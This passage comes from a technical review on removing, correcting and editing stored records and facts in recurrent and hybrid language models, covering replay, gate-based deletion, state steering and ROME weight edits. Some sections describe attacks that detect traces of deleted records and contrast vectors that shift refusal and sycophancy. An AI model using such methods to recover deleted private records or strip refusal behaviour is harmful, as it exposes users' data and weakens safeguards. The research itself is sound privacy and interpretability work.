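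The model answered all 120 questions about the retained records correctly in every condition. Masking with transport changed the log probability of those answers by only about 0.0001 per token. But this is an easy test of specificity because the retained records came before the deleted one. The deleted record had therefore not affected their cache entries, and the attention layers could still read those entries even if an edit had damaged the recurrent state.

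The attacker also had to know the code in advance and have access to probabilities. Ramesh did not test attackers who adapt their prompts or who see only ordinary replies. Some measurements of the state used real clinical tables and notes, but the comparison of conditions used only synthetic records. Ramesh is the study's sole author, so an independent replication would strengthen it.

### Attention can preserve what the recurrent state has lost

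Full transport alone left all 40 codes recoverable because it did not change the attention cache. In a more extreme test, Ramesh used a synthetic patient record containing the ward code OBSIDIAN-TWO and set every recurrent matrix in Kimi Linear to zero, leaving the attention entries and short convolution windows unchanged. The code was still the model's top prediction, with a probability of 88.1% for its first token.

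Closing all the write gates and setting the decay to zero in every recurrent layer would have the same immediate effect on the matrices. So in a hybrid, a record can remain fully available even after the most drastic use of memory gates. This was a single example, but the results for receipt subtraction in the 40 contexts are consistent with it.

### Tests on other recurrent models

Ramesh repeated the main measurements on other models, including Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid with delta-rule layers. In that model, replay matched the never-stored run for all 32 records, whether a short or a long text followed. In the three layers Ramesh inspected, full transport left an average of 52% of the record's effect on the state after about 90 tokens and 58% after about 530. Ramesh also checked Kimi Linear with its original weights and got results similar to those with the compressed 8-bit weights, so the compression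 doesn't explain why transport failed.

Ramesh predicted the results for three more models before running them. Mamba-2 and the hybrid Falcon-H1 use decay, so the ledger should suffice when later inputs stay fixed. RWKV-7 uses a delta-rule-type transition, so it should need full transport. The predictions held with fixed inputs: the predicted correction for each model was accurate to within about three parts in a million, while the ledger's error on RWKV-7 reached 19% of the state's size. With real inputs, full transport typically left as large a difference as no edit in all three models.

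The effect on the secret depended on the architecture. Before the correction, each token of the secret was 1.7 times as likely in Mamba-2, and 2.2 times as likely in RWKV-7, as in the never-stored state. Full transport left each token about 21% less likely than in that state in Mamba-2 and about 26% less likely in RWKV-7. A drop below the never-stored level could itself reveal the deletion. In Falcon-H1, as in Kimi Linear, the correction barely changed the secret's probability.

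These corrections replaced only the recurrent matrices and left the convolution windows in Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1, and a similar buffer in RWKV-7, unchanged. The experiment therefore does not show which component caused the remaining difference.

Convolution can carry content into the state even when an operator tries to block it beforehand. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, studied this in a small vision model with one Mamba layer that reads patches of lung scans. Setting the step size Δ to zero at a hidden patch does not keep its content out of the state, because the convolution has already mixed that content into the next few patches.

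Parveen and Zia set the hidden patches to zero before the convolution and ignored their positions when the model made its prediction. In all 15 trained models, changing the hidden patches did not change the output at all, with or without a gate on Δ. When they left open a path that had to be closed, the largest change in the model's raw output scores was between 4.1 and 6.7. The output is guaranteed to stay the same only while the choice of hidden patches stays fixed. In an earlier model that chose them from the image, new content in the hidden patches made the model stop hiding them.

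### What replay costs

Replay needs a checkpoint from before the record and enough time to reprocess every token after the record. For Kimi Linear, a checkpoint of the recurrent and convolution state takes 41.4 MiB, however long the conversation is. Ramesh's version of transport instead stores 481 KiB for every later token, so it needs more storage than a checkpoint after about 88 tokens. In this implementation, replay was exact and also faster than transport, taking 1.32 milliseconds per token compared with 9.4 milliseconds.

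In a conversation with 128 records, deleting the newest required no replay because no text followed it. Deleting the oldest took 6.70 seconds, almost as long as the 6.77 seconds needed to rebuild the entire state. Saving fewer checkpoints reduced storage a great deal for a modest increase in average time:

| Checkpoints saved | Storage | Average replay time |
|---|---|---|
| Before every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
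| Before every 16th record | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s |
| Before every 32nd record | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 s |
| Before the oldest record only | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s |

The times for sparse checkpoints are estimates from nine measured replays, and the storage figures leave out the attention cache. Even at 1.32 milliseconds per token, replaying 100,000 tokens would take more than two minutes.

Software that serves hybrid models already saves similar checkpoints so that it can reuse its computation on opening text that several requests share. A recurrent checkpoint summarises everything before it and cannot be cut back to an earlier position (*HiState*, 2026). *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts one checkpoint for Qwen3.5-4B at about 49 MiB, roughly 1,500 times the size of one token's entries in the attention cache. Saving one at every token would take far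 too much memory, and the serving system SGLang saves one every 8,192 tokens by default. According to *FrontierReplay* (2026), vLLM saves one every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B.

If the nearest checkpoint falls well before the record, replay also has to reprocess the text in between. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) places a limited number of checkpoints where they should save the most work on future requests. A service that expects deletion requests could instead save a checkpoint just before each record a user may later withdraw. When a record is withdrawn, the service would also have to discard any checkpoints made after it, since the record influenced them.

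Liu and colleagues avoid checkpoints by reconstructing an approximate state from recent text alone, which preserves 91.4% to 100% of normal quality on average. They did not test this method for deletion, and it would not be a safe way to delete a record because it reuses activations saved during the original run. If the model computed those activations after reading the record, they may reflect it.

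### Replacing a record and deleting several

Replay can also correct a record. The operator restores the checkpoint, feeds in the new version and reruns the rest of the conversation. In one of Ramesh's examples, the model's answer about a patient's mother changed from "Breast cancer" to "Benign breast lump" after 0.16 seconds of replay. Masking the old statement only made the model answer that the patient had not mentioned the mother's health.

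In twelve more contexts, the model always gave the old answer before the correction and the new one after it. Its corrected state also matched the state from a run that had contained the corrected record from the start. Ramesh then deleted six pairs of records in both possible orders, adding a new record between the two deletions. After each of the 36 operations, the state matched that of a fresh run on the remaining records, so errors did not build up from one edit to the next.

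Replay does not remove copies in later messages, which Ramesh again kept unchanged.

### Memories that keep records separate

Some memories keep a separate entry for each item, which makes it possible to delete an item with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about what the deletion achieves. Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, studies a memory that gives each stored key a coefficient αᵢ. The output for a query q is

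o(q) = Σ αᵢκ(q, xᵢ)vᵢ / Σ αᵢκ(q, xᵢ)

xᵢ is a stored key, vᵢ is its value, and κ measures how similar the query is to the key. The coefficients come from fitting a boundary around the keys, as in a support vector machine, and many of them are zero. An item with a coefficient of zero adds nothing to either sum, so removing it doesn't change any current output.

The certificate can become invalid when the memory receives new items. In Ramesh's example, the memory holds the keys (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.9), and the third has a coefficient of zero. If a new key then arrives at (0, −10), a fit to the full history gives the third key a coefficient of 0.033. A memory that had already discarded the third key would produce different results.

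Deleting an item with a positive coefficient requires refitting the remaining keys. The coefficients must add up to one, and each has a fixed upper limit. If the limit is 1/6, at least six items must remain, so a memory with twelve items can delete five but not seven. A faster update that adjusts the existing fit worked in 1,199 of 1,200 separate trials but failed in 14 of 80 long sequences of deletions and additions. After Ramesh added a check on every result and a full refit as a fallback, all 5,120 operations succeeded.

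This guarantee treats the surviving keys and values as given, even if the model computed them after reading the deleted record. Ramesh (2026) measured the consequences in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* by adding the same mechanism to Gemma 3, Google's open transformer. The edited memory matched a fresh fit to the surviving entries almost perfectly, but it did not match that of a model that had reread the conversation without the record.

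The deleted answer appeared in 15 of 96 test conversations with the edited model, compared with 13 after a full rebuild and 54 after an instruction to forget. A rebuilt model can still produce some answers by chance or inference. In a smaller pilot, the edit lowered the deleted answer's log probability to 1.75 nats below what it would have been if the answer had never been stored, an overshoot like the one in Mamba-2 and RWKV-7.

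An attack on 16 individual records could also detect traces. When Ramesh pooled the scores from all the records, the AUC was 0.517, close to guessing, but analysing each record separately gave AUCs from 0.53 to 0.73. Records differ in how predictable their contents are, so pooling can hide a consistent shift within each one. The AUC of 0.519 for masking with transport in Kimi Linear is also pooled, so it may understate what an attacker could learn about a particular record.

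The edit took about 25 seconds, the same as rebuilding the modified model's memory. Rebuilding the original Gemma's memory took 0.7 seconds.

To avoid traces in the surviving entries, a model has to compute each entry without reading the others. In *Memory as a Cache*, Wang and Liu (2026) trained language models that encode each block of 64 tokens separately and combine the blocks only when they read from memory. Deleting a block's entries then leaves exactly the memory the model would have had without that block, whatever the model's weights or the order of earlier edits. In all 40 tests on pretrained models, deleting the block with a hidden fact reduced recall to the level of a model that had never received it.

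Deleting a block and continuing to generate was between 8.5 and 452 times as fast as recomputing the later entries of a comparable transformer. The larger gains came from contexts far longer than those used in training. The block model's prediction error was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of a transformer that represents token positions the same way. It was 7.4% to 8.5% higher than that of a transformer using the more common rotary method.

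Developers have to choose this design before training, and its memory grows with the text, unlike a recurrent state. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) applies a similar principle to image classifiers that look up examples in an external memory, so an operator can remove an example by deleting its key.

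## Overwriting the state directly

An engineer can also leave every gate alone and edit the numbers that the gates have produced. Ramesh's subtraction of a receipt is one such edit, but it requires a saved copy of what the record changed. Most other edits use a direction instead, which is a vector of the same size as the state that represents a behaviour or a word. If S is the state written out as one long vector and d is a direction of length 1, the basic operations are:

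S + md  (add)

S − (S·d)d  (project out)

S → S*  (replace)

Here m is the strength of the edit, S·d is the state's component along d, and S* is a state from another run. If the state is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), adding 2d gives (5, 4) and projecting d out gives (0, 4). *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the first two operations for a transformer's activations, and both work the same way on a recurrent state.

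### Adding a contrast vector

A contrast vector is the model's average state in examples of one behaviour minus its average state in examples of the opposite behaviour. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, computed contrast vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used two versions of each multiple-choice question, one ending with the answer that matched the behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. Subtracting the averages cancels most of what the two versions share. They then multiplied the vector, usually by a number between −3 and 3, and added it to the model's state. A negative multiplier should make the behaviour less likely.

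This changed the behaviour of Mamba and RWKV-v5. Paulo and colleagues also steered the residual stream, the vector for the current token that passes from layer to layer. Using both edits changed behaviour slightly more than either alone, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the residual stream already changes the state, which would make editing the state directly partly redundant. The effects were modest. Steering the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour in Mamba by at most 0.15, and had almost no effect on sycophancy or refusal.

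State steering does have a practical advantage, because the state carries a single edit forward. In one example, Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to RWKV-v5's state just before the response, and the model wrote a story about dogs in French. They give only a few such examples and report no success rate.

Contrast vectors can also represent operations. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for changes to a program, such as squaring its result. Each vector came from examples whose functions, programming languages and wording differed from those in the prompt it was later used to edit. Adding the vectors to the state of RWKV-7 produced the correct program in 111 of 160 cases. In 48 of the 49 failures, the output still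 showed a visible attempt at the change.

### Finding the direction for a word

Changing a specific word requires a direction for that word. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, find one with the Jacobian lens, a method first developed for transformers. They measure how a small change to each number in a layer's state affects the model's last layer at the current and later tokens. Averaging the results over 1,000 passages gives a matrix J.

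Multiplying the state by J translates it into the terms of the last layer, and the model's output weights then convert it into a score for every word. These scores show which words the state makes the model more likely to produce. If u is the vector of output weights for a given word, Jᵀu gives the change to the state that most favours that word.

Wang and Reid tested the lens on a prompt that asks what lies across the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle. The prompt never names Seattle, but in one layer of Mamba-2 the lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at the tokens for "its northern border". The recurrent state therefore kept information that the residual stream no longer showed.

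### Moving the state from one word to another

Suppose a model is about to answer "Canada" when asked to name a country, and a researcher wants "Brazil" instead. If a and b are the directions for the source and target words, each of length 1, sign-guarded steering changes the state x to

x′ = x + |x·a|(b − a)

With source direction a = (1, 0) and target direction b = (0, 1), the guarded formula changes the state (2, 1) to (0, 3). An earlier method, coordinate exchange, swaps the two components and gives (1, 2). In the state (−2, 1), the target component is already larger than the source component, and swapping them gives (1, −2), where the source component is larger. The absolute value in the guarded formula prevents this reversal and gives (−4, 3). The formula always raises the target component relative to the source component by 2|x·a|(1 − a·b), which is 4 in both examples.

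Wang and Reid tested this with questions that asked for a member of a category, such as a country or a fruit. The target was a word outside the model's top ten predictions, and an edit succeeded if it brought that word into the top five. They applied the edits at every token of the prompt, in layers from the middle half of the model. The number of successes was:

| Model | Trials | Exchange, both places | Guarded, both places | Guarded, residual stream only | Guarded, state only |
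|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 85 | 426 | 417 | 290 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 114 | 333 | 291 | 258 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 207 | 677 | 713 | 662 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (hybrid) | 621 | 130 | 621 | 605 | 489 |

The joint edits make the state look more important than it was. When Wang and Reid left the state unedited, Nemotron's perfect score fell by only 16, and Mamba-3 did better. Guarded edits to the state did work on their own, but exchanging words in the state alone succeeded in only 1 trial on Mamba-2 and none on Nemotron.

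The direction of the edit clearly mattered. Random state edits of the same size never succeeded on Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 and succeeded at most 17 times on Nemotron. Reversing the guarded edit on Mamba-2 also gave no successes. Size mattered too, because when Wang and Reid capped the edit at a small fixed fraction of the state's size, successes on Mamba-2 fell from 258 to 49, although the target's rank improved in 332 of the 335 trials. Guarded steering and exchange make edits of different sizes, so the table does not show which works better at a given size.

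### Saying the new word without using it

A successful replacement should also change the conclusions that follow from the replaced fact. Wang and Reid tested this with 90 two-step questions. One question asked for a first name, and replacing Einstein with Newton should have changed the answer to "Isaac". With guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream, all four recurrent models answered "Newton" instead.

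This was the most common result of the joint edits on three of the four models:

| Model | New answer, state only | Edited word, state only | New answer, both places | Edited word, both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 5 | 31 | 1 | 73 |

Mamba-3 is the main exception. When Wang and Reid replaced an elephant with a snake only in the model's state, it correctly changed its answer to "tongue", but it answered "snake" when they edited the residual stream as well. The joint edit may push "snake" so strongly toward the output that it displaces the correct answer, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

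Before any edit, the models answered only between 20 and 49 of these 90 questions correctly, so some failures may reflect missing knowledge. Even so, the results are discouraging for correcting records. A model might repeat a patient's new diagnosis when asked for it and still give treatment advice based on the old one.

### Replacing a whole state

Replacing the entire state doesn't require finding a direction. *State Soup* (2024) describes a library of Mamba states, each saved after the model read 32 examples of a task. The model can load a saved state to perform the task without rereading the examples, and mixing several states improved its performance.

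Christensen and colleagues had RWKV-7 read a program in one language, then transferred the resulting state into a prompt that contained no program and asked for the same function in another language. All 307 transfers worked, while the model never produced the function from the same prompts without a transferred state. They had selected cases in which the model succeeded when it read the program normally.

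A transferred state can carry a program's exact text as well as its function. When the requested language was the same as the original, RWKV-7 reproduced the program word for word in 35 of 40 cases, as often as when the program was in the prompt. Replacing a whole state discards everything the old one held, so it is a poor way to correct one record in a long conversation. WriteSAE, a method described in *LatentPort* (2026), makes smaller changes by replacing or amplifying individual writes in Gated DeltaNet and related models.

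### Editing the state and cache of a hybrid

An edit to a hybrid model has to change both the state and the attention cache. Christensen and colleagues edited both in Qwen3.6-27B, which combines Gated DeltaNet layers with attention. Each prompt described a function, such as one that adds up the digits of a number, and ended with the same formatting instruction. Without changing the prompt, the researchers wanted to make the model write a different function from the one described.

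After the model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked attention to the description. They then edited the formatting instruction's cache entries by adding the average difference between prompts for the new function and prompts for the old one. That completed the edit in a transformer, but Qwen's recurrent layers still held the old description, so the researchers also added the corresponding average difference to each recurrent state.

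Qwen could write the new function after both stores were edited. Christensen and colleagues do not report a score for editing the cache alone, so it is unclear how much the state edit contributed. In a separate test, they blocked attention to an example program and made no other edit. Qwen still wrote a correct program in 177 of 360 cases. Gemma-4-31B, which has no recurrent state, did so in 282 of 360, so later cache entries can also preserve the content.

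### What the gates do to an edit afterwards

Once an edit is in the state, the gates treat it like any other stored content. The update equations in *SinkState* (2026) show what happens to a change E after one more token, if the edit does not affect that token's keys, values or gates:

Mamba-2: αE

Gated DeltaNet: αE(I − βkkᵀ)

In Mamba-2, decay shrinks the whole change to the state by the factor α. Later writes don't remove what remains, but they add other content that can obscure it. In Gated DeltaNet, a later token can also erase the part of the change stored at that token's key. For example, with α = 0.9, β = 1 and the key (1, 0), a change of (1, 1) becomes (0, 0.9).

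The edit's effect can outlast the edit. Once RWKV-v5 had written the first few words of its story in French, those words became part of its input and would have encouraged more French even if the original change had faded. Later tokens can also undo a deletion by writing the removed content back, if the residual stream or the attention cache still contains it. Wang and Reid repeated their edits at every token of the prompt, so their results do not show how long a single edit lasts.

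Two studies of a much smaller model followed a single edit over time. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent model with 192 numbers in its state to predict the motion of two colliding objects. To change an object's velocity, they added a combination of four fixed vectors to the state, using a fitted formula to calculate the combination from the objects' current motion and the requested change. After the edit, the model predicted the altered motion for 12 further steps without new observations. The method met its preregistered standard of working in at least two of three newly trained models. Edits to an object's position failed the specificity tests.

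In *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the same researchers traced where the change went. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of it (measured by squared size) still lay along the original four vectors. Most of it had moved to other directions, which Chen and Liu found by passing the four vectors through a linear approximation of the model's own updates. These directions captured 87% to 97% of the change after one step and 88% to 98% after 12 steps. An LSTM showed the same pattern.

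Someone checking whether content is gone could therefore test along the direction of the original edit and find almost nothing, even though the edit still affects the model's predictions.

### Replacing a word and erasing it

Wang and Reid came closest to an erasure test when they projected words out of Mamba-2's state. At each token and edited layer, they chose up to ten directions that best accounted for what they could read with the lens, and removed them. The model had answered 37 questions correctly before the edit, and it still answered all of them correctly afterward. Removing directions in the same way from the residual stream left only 22 correct.

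The answers may have depended on parts of the state outside those directions, or the residual stream may have carried what the model needed. Removing the words the lens finds therefore does not ensure that the model can no longer use the information. The lens can also miss content. When asked about the month whose birthstone is emerald, Mamba-2 correctly gave the month's number, 5, but "May" never entered the top 100 words read from its state.

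Guarded steering would be a risky way to delete a word because it can leave its own trace. In the earlier example, it moved the source component from −2 to −4, farther from zero. The model might then assign the old word an unusually low probability, which could reveal the deletion. Subtracting a contrast vector may instead leave behind the details that distinguish a particular record, because the vector describes an average.

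None of these experiments on language models compared the edited state with the state the model would have had if it had never stored the record, or checked whether other records in the same context remained intact. The category test counted an edit as successful if the new word entered the top five, even if the old word was still there.

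## Changing facts stored in the weights of Mamba

A Mamba model with an empty state can still complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", because it learned this in training. Setting the state to zero doesn't erase the fact, because as soon as the model reads "Eiffel Tower" again, the weights compute the same information and the layers write it into their states. To change the answer in every later conversation, an engineer has to change the model's weights.

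In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) changed facts stored in Mamba's weights using a method developed for transformers.

### Rank-one model editing

The method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes a single matrix in a single layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to the feed-forward module, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME takes four steps:

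1. It treats the module's second matrix, W, as an associative memory. If the vector k represents a subject and Wk represents what the model recalls about it, then W stores values at keys, much as a recurrent state does.
2. It finds the subject's key, k\*. The model reads the name "Space Needle" after 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, and ROME averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name.
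3. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces W's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
4. It adds a matrix to W so that the key k\* now returns v\*.

The last step uses the formula

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

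The added matrix has rank one because it is one column multiplied by one row. C is KKᵀ, where K contains the keys that normally enter W. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that return v\* for k\*, the edited matrix changes the outputs for the other keys least, measured by squared error.

If C were the identity matrix and k\* had length 1, ROME's formula would reduce to W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ, which is the delta rule with β = 1. Including C helps preserve the values at keys that overlap with k\*. In the earlier example with the state (5, 8.75), a delta-rule erase at the key (1, 0) also reduced the value at the key (0.6, 0.8) from 10 to 7. ROME's formula, with C computed from these two keys, gives the state (0, 12.5), which returns 0 at the first key and still returns 10 at the second. A real matrix has to work for far more keys than it has input dimensions,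 so the formula can only limit the overall damage to other keys' values.

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures specificity, as the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer stays more probable than the inserted one. The results for GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, were (in percent):

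| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuned models learned the new facts but often gave the same new answer for other subjects, while models edited with ROME mostly avoided this. An edit can count as effective even if the old answer keeps a substantial probability, so a high efficacy score is weak evidence that the old fact is gone. ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit changes the Space Needle's location, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing that answer takes a second edit. MEMIT, a later method for transformers, spreads its edits over several layers, which disturbs each layer less than ROME does, according to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026).

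### Three matrices in a Mamba layer

The original Mamba has no feed-forward modules, so Sharma and colleagues had to find other matrices to edit. If x is the vector that enters a layer for the current token, the layer computes:

a = W_a x  (input to the convolution and the state)

s = SSM(SiLU(Conv(a)))  (what the layer reads from its state)

g = SiLU(W_g x)  (output gate)

o = W_o(s ⊙ g)  (output)

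Conv is the short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, and SSM is the state update and the read. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so Mamba's output gate can exceed 1 or be slightly negative. The layer adds o to the residual stream.

Sharma and colleagues edited W_a, W_g and W_o one at a time. Only an edit to W_a can change what the layer writes into its own state, because W_g and W_o act after the layer has read its state. But an edit to W_g or W_o changes the input to the layers above, which may then write something different into their states, so the new fact can still reach later tokens.

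### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Before editing the model, Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to see which parts of Mamba-2.8b matter for recalling a fact. They tested 400 facts from six relations, such as capital cities and company headquarters, and ran the model three times for each fact. In one example, the first prompt is "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the model predicts "basketball". The second run replaces Michael Jordan with Pelé, and the model predicts "soccer". The third run repeats the Pelé prompt, but the researchers replace one internal vector with its counterpart from the Jordan run.

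The indirect effect is the share of the lost probability that this replacement restores. If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.45 in the third, the replacement restores half of the lost probability, so the indirect effect is 0.5.

Two places in the residual stream had large effects: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The second is unsurprising because a vector copied there carries most of the finished computation. Meng and colleagues had found the same two places in GPT-2 XL.

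In transformers, feed-forward modules have their main effect at the subject, and attention at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the output of the state path mattered only at the end of the prompt, much like attention, but no component mattered only at the subject. The output gate came closest to that pattern, but its effects were very weak.

Sharma and colleagues then restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while blocking one component by holding it at its values from the Pelé run. Up to about layer 27, blocking the layer's whole output did the most damage, followed by blocking the gate and then the state path. This comparison favours W_o, because blocking the layer's output also blocks the other two.

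### Edits to 2,000 facts

Research on transformers had already found that patching does not always identify the best place for an edit. Sharma and colleagues therefore tried ROME on all three matrices across the layers of the model, using the first 2,000 CounterFact records. Each matrix gave high overall scores in a range of early to middle layers, but with different weaknesses:

| Edited matrix | What it feeds | Result |
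|---|---|---|
| W_a | Convolution and state | Poor paraphrase scores in early layers |
| W_g | Output gate | Sudden drops in efficacy and paraphrase scores at some middle layers, and a decline after about layer 43 |
| W_o | Residual stream | Best overall, with a decline after about layer 43 |

W_o scored better than the other two matrices on paraphrases and about as well on neighbouring facts. The study plots the scores by layer instead of listing them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

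ROME could insert facts by editing W_g, but on their project page Sharma and colleagues call the gate unpredictable after layer 30. The cause of the sudden drops is unclear. W_g had looked like a natural counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward matrix because its output bypasses the layer's convolution and state, and because its small effects in the patching experiment appeared mostly at the subject.

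They ran the same test on the feed-forward modules of Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. ROME again worked across a range of layers, and they conclude that W_o in Mamba can be edited much like the feed-forward matrix in Pythia and GPT models. However, the two models are not equally capable. Gu and Dao report an average accuracy of 63.3% on six standard tests for Mamba-2.8b and 59.1% for Pythia-2.8b. With only one model of each type, small differences between them would be weak evidence about the architectures. The three CounterFact scores also don't measure whether an edit makes the model worse at unrelated text.

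### The step size was not edited

Sharma and colleagues liken Mamba's gate to those in LSTMs, which may suggest that they edited a memory gate. But W_g feeds an output gate. Mamba's memory gate is the step size Δ, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, show that it has a projection of its own:

Δ = softplus(W_Δ c + b_Δ)

Here c is the token's vector after the convolution and SiLU. Sharma and colleagues did not edit W_Δ, so neither the successful edits to W_g nor the failures show whether memory gates are a good place to change a fact.

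The edits to W_a may have altered Δ indirectly, because the layer computes Δ from the output of the convolution. An edit that changes a at the subject's last token can therefore change how the state decays and what the layer writes to it at that token and the next three. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of changing the content.

None of these studies tested an edit to W_Δ, but ROME's formula could also apply there, because W_Δ is also a matrix that turns one vector into another. Each channel has its own step size Δ, so changing the pattern of step sizes might change which features of the subject enter the state. But a larger Δ also speeds up decay, so the edit could erase part of the conversation from the state every time somebody mentioned the subject.

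### How facts move between tokens

The model can answer correctly only if the information it retrieves at the subject's name reaches the last token of the prompt. Researchers study this transfer in transformers with attention knockout. They set the attention from one token to another to zero and measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls.

Because Mamba has no attention weights to remove, Sharma and colleagues first tried subtracting one token's contribution from what the layer read at a later token. The model could often still refer to the earlier token, because the convolution had already mixed it into the next three tokens, which carried it into the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a clear case of such mixing in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. When the model had to work out which of several people received a gift, the convolution in layer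 39 moved each name one position forward before it entered the state.

Sharma and colleagues blocked a token's path to all later tokens by replacing its input to the convolution with an average vector. They did this for 700 facts, ten layers at a time. Blocking the subject did the most harm in the earliest layers, where the model puts together names that span several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes information about the subject onward. Blocking the other words of the prompt, which specify what the question is about, cut the probability of the correct answer by up to half in the early middle layers.

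In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked the influence of one token on another. This influence is the product of the earlier token's B, the decay factors in between and the later token's C, and they set it to zero in nine layers at a time. They used 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models in their main comparison answered correctly. In Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon Mamba and GPT-2, the correct answer became much less likely when they blocked the path from the subject to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle. GPT-2 needed the words that specify the relation mostly in the earliest layers, while the Mamba models needed them in later ones.

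In a second experiment, Endy and colleagues ranked each layer's channels by the part of the memory gate's decay that stays fixed after training, then blocked either the slowest third or the fastest third. Blocking only the slow channels lowered the probability of the correct answer about as much as blocking every channel, while blocking the fast ones had little or no effect. Knowledge about the subject therefore seems to reach the answer mainly through the slow channels. Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational. They removed the channels' contributions without changing any decay factor, and they note that knockouts cannot explain what gates do within a single token.

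Blocking the last token's contribution to its own reading in the final nine layers of the original Mamba raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The paper does not explain this rise, but a knockout can evidently change an answer for reasons other than missing information.

An operator might use such a block to suppress a trained fact during a session. But the block would also suppress other things the model knows about the same subject, and the fact would return once the operator removed the block.

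### Newer recurrent and hybrid models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to edit individual facts in the weights of Mamba-2, Mamba-3, a delta-rule network or a hybrid. Some papers on transformer editing may be exceptions, if they included a hybrid such as Qwen3.5 among their test models. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, from November 2026, still describes the feed-forward layers of transformers as the usual target. Wang and Reid steered Mamba-3 without changing its weights.

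In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that findings on Mamba carry over to hybrids. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving items from a small dictionary or list. With only the state, accuracy fell to zero.

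Instructions to answer in a particular language showed the opposite pattern. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the state, but almost always answered in the wrong language with only the cache. Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the models answered with the value from the first context in the language requested in the second.

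These tests cover information in the context, and models may process facts learned in training differently. But if attention also carries those facts from the subject to the answer, the slow recurrent channels that matter in Mamba may matter much less in a hybrid. Anyone editing a hybrid would have to repeat the patching and knockout experiments on it to find out.

### How decay affects what a model memorises

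Decay can also influence whether a model stores information in its weights at all. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Importance of Gating*, using a task that a model can solve in two ways. There are P items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. In each example, the model reads a list of items with their labels, but every label has a small probability ε of being flipped. It then sees one item again and has to give the label that item had in the list. A model that memorises the fixed labels in its weights is right with probability 1 − ε, while one that looks the label up in its context can always be right.

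Their simplified model is a single Mamba-2 head with one decay parameter. If α is the share of an item's write that survives until the question, then at the start of training

growth of lookup / growth of memorisation = Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

The formula includes P because the model has to memorise each item separately, whereas every example helps it learn to look up labels. Suppose there are 100 items, flips in 10% of cases and 50 tokens between the item and the question. With a decay factor of 0.99 per token, α is about 0.6 and lookup initially grows about 18 times as fast as memorisation. With a factor of 0.9, α is about 0.005 and memorisation initially grows about 300 times as fast as lookup.

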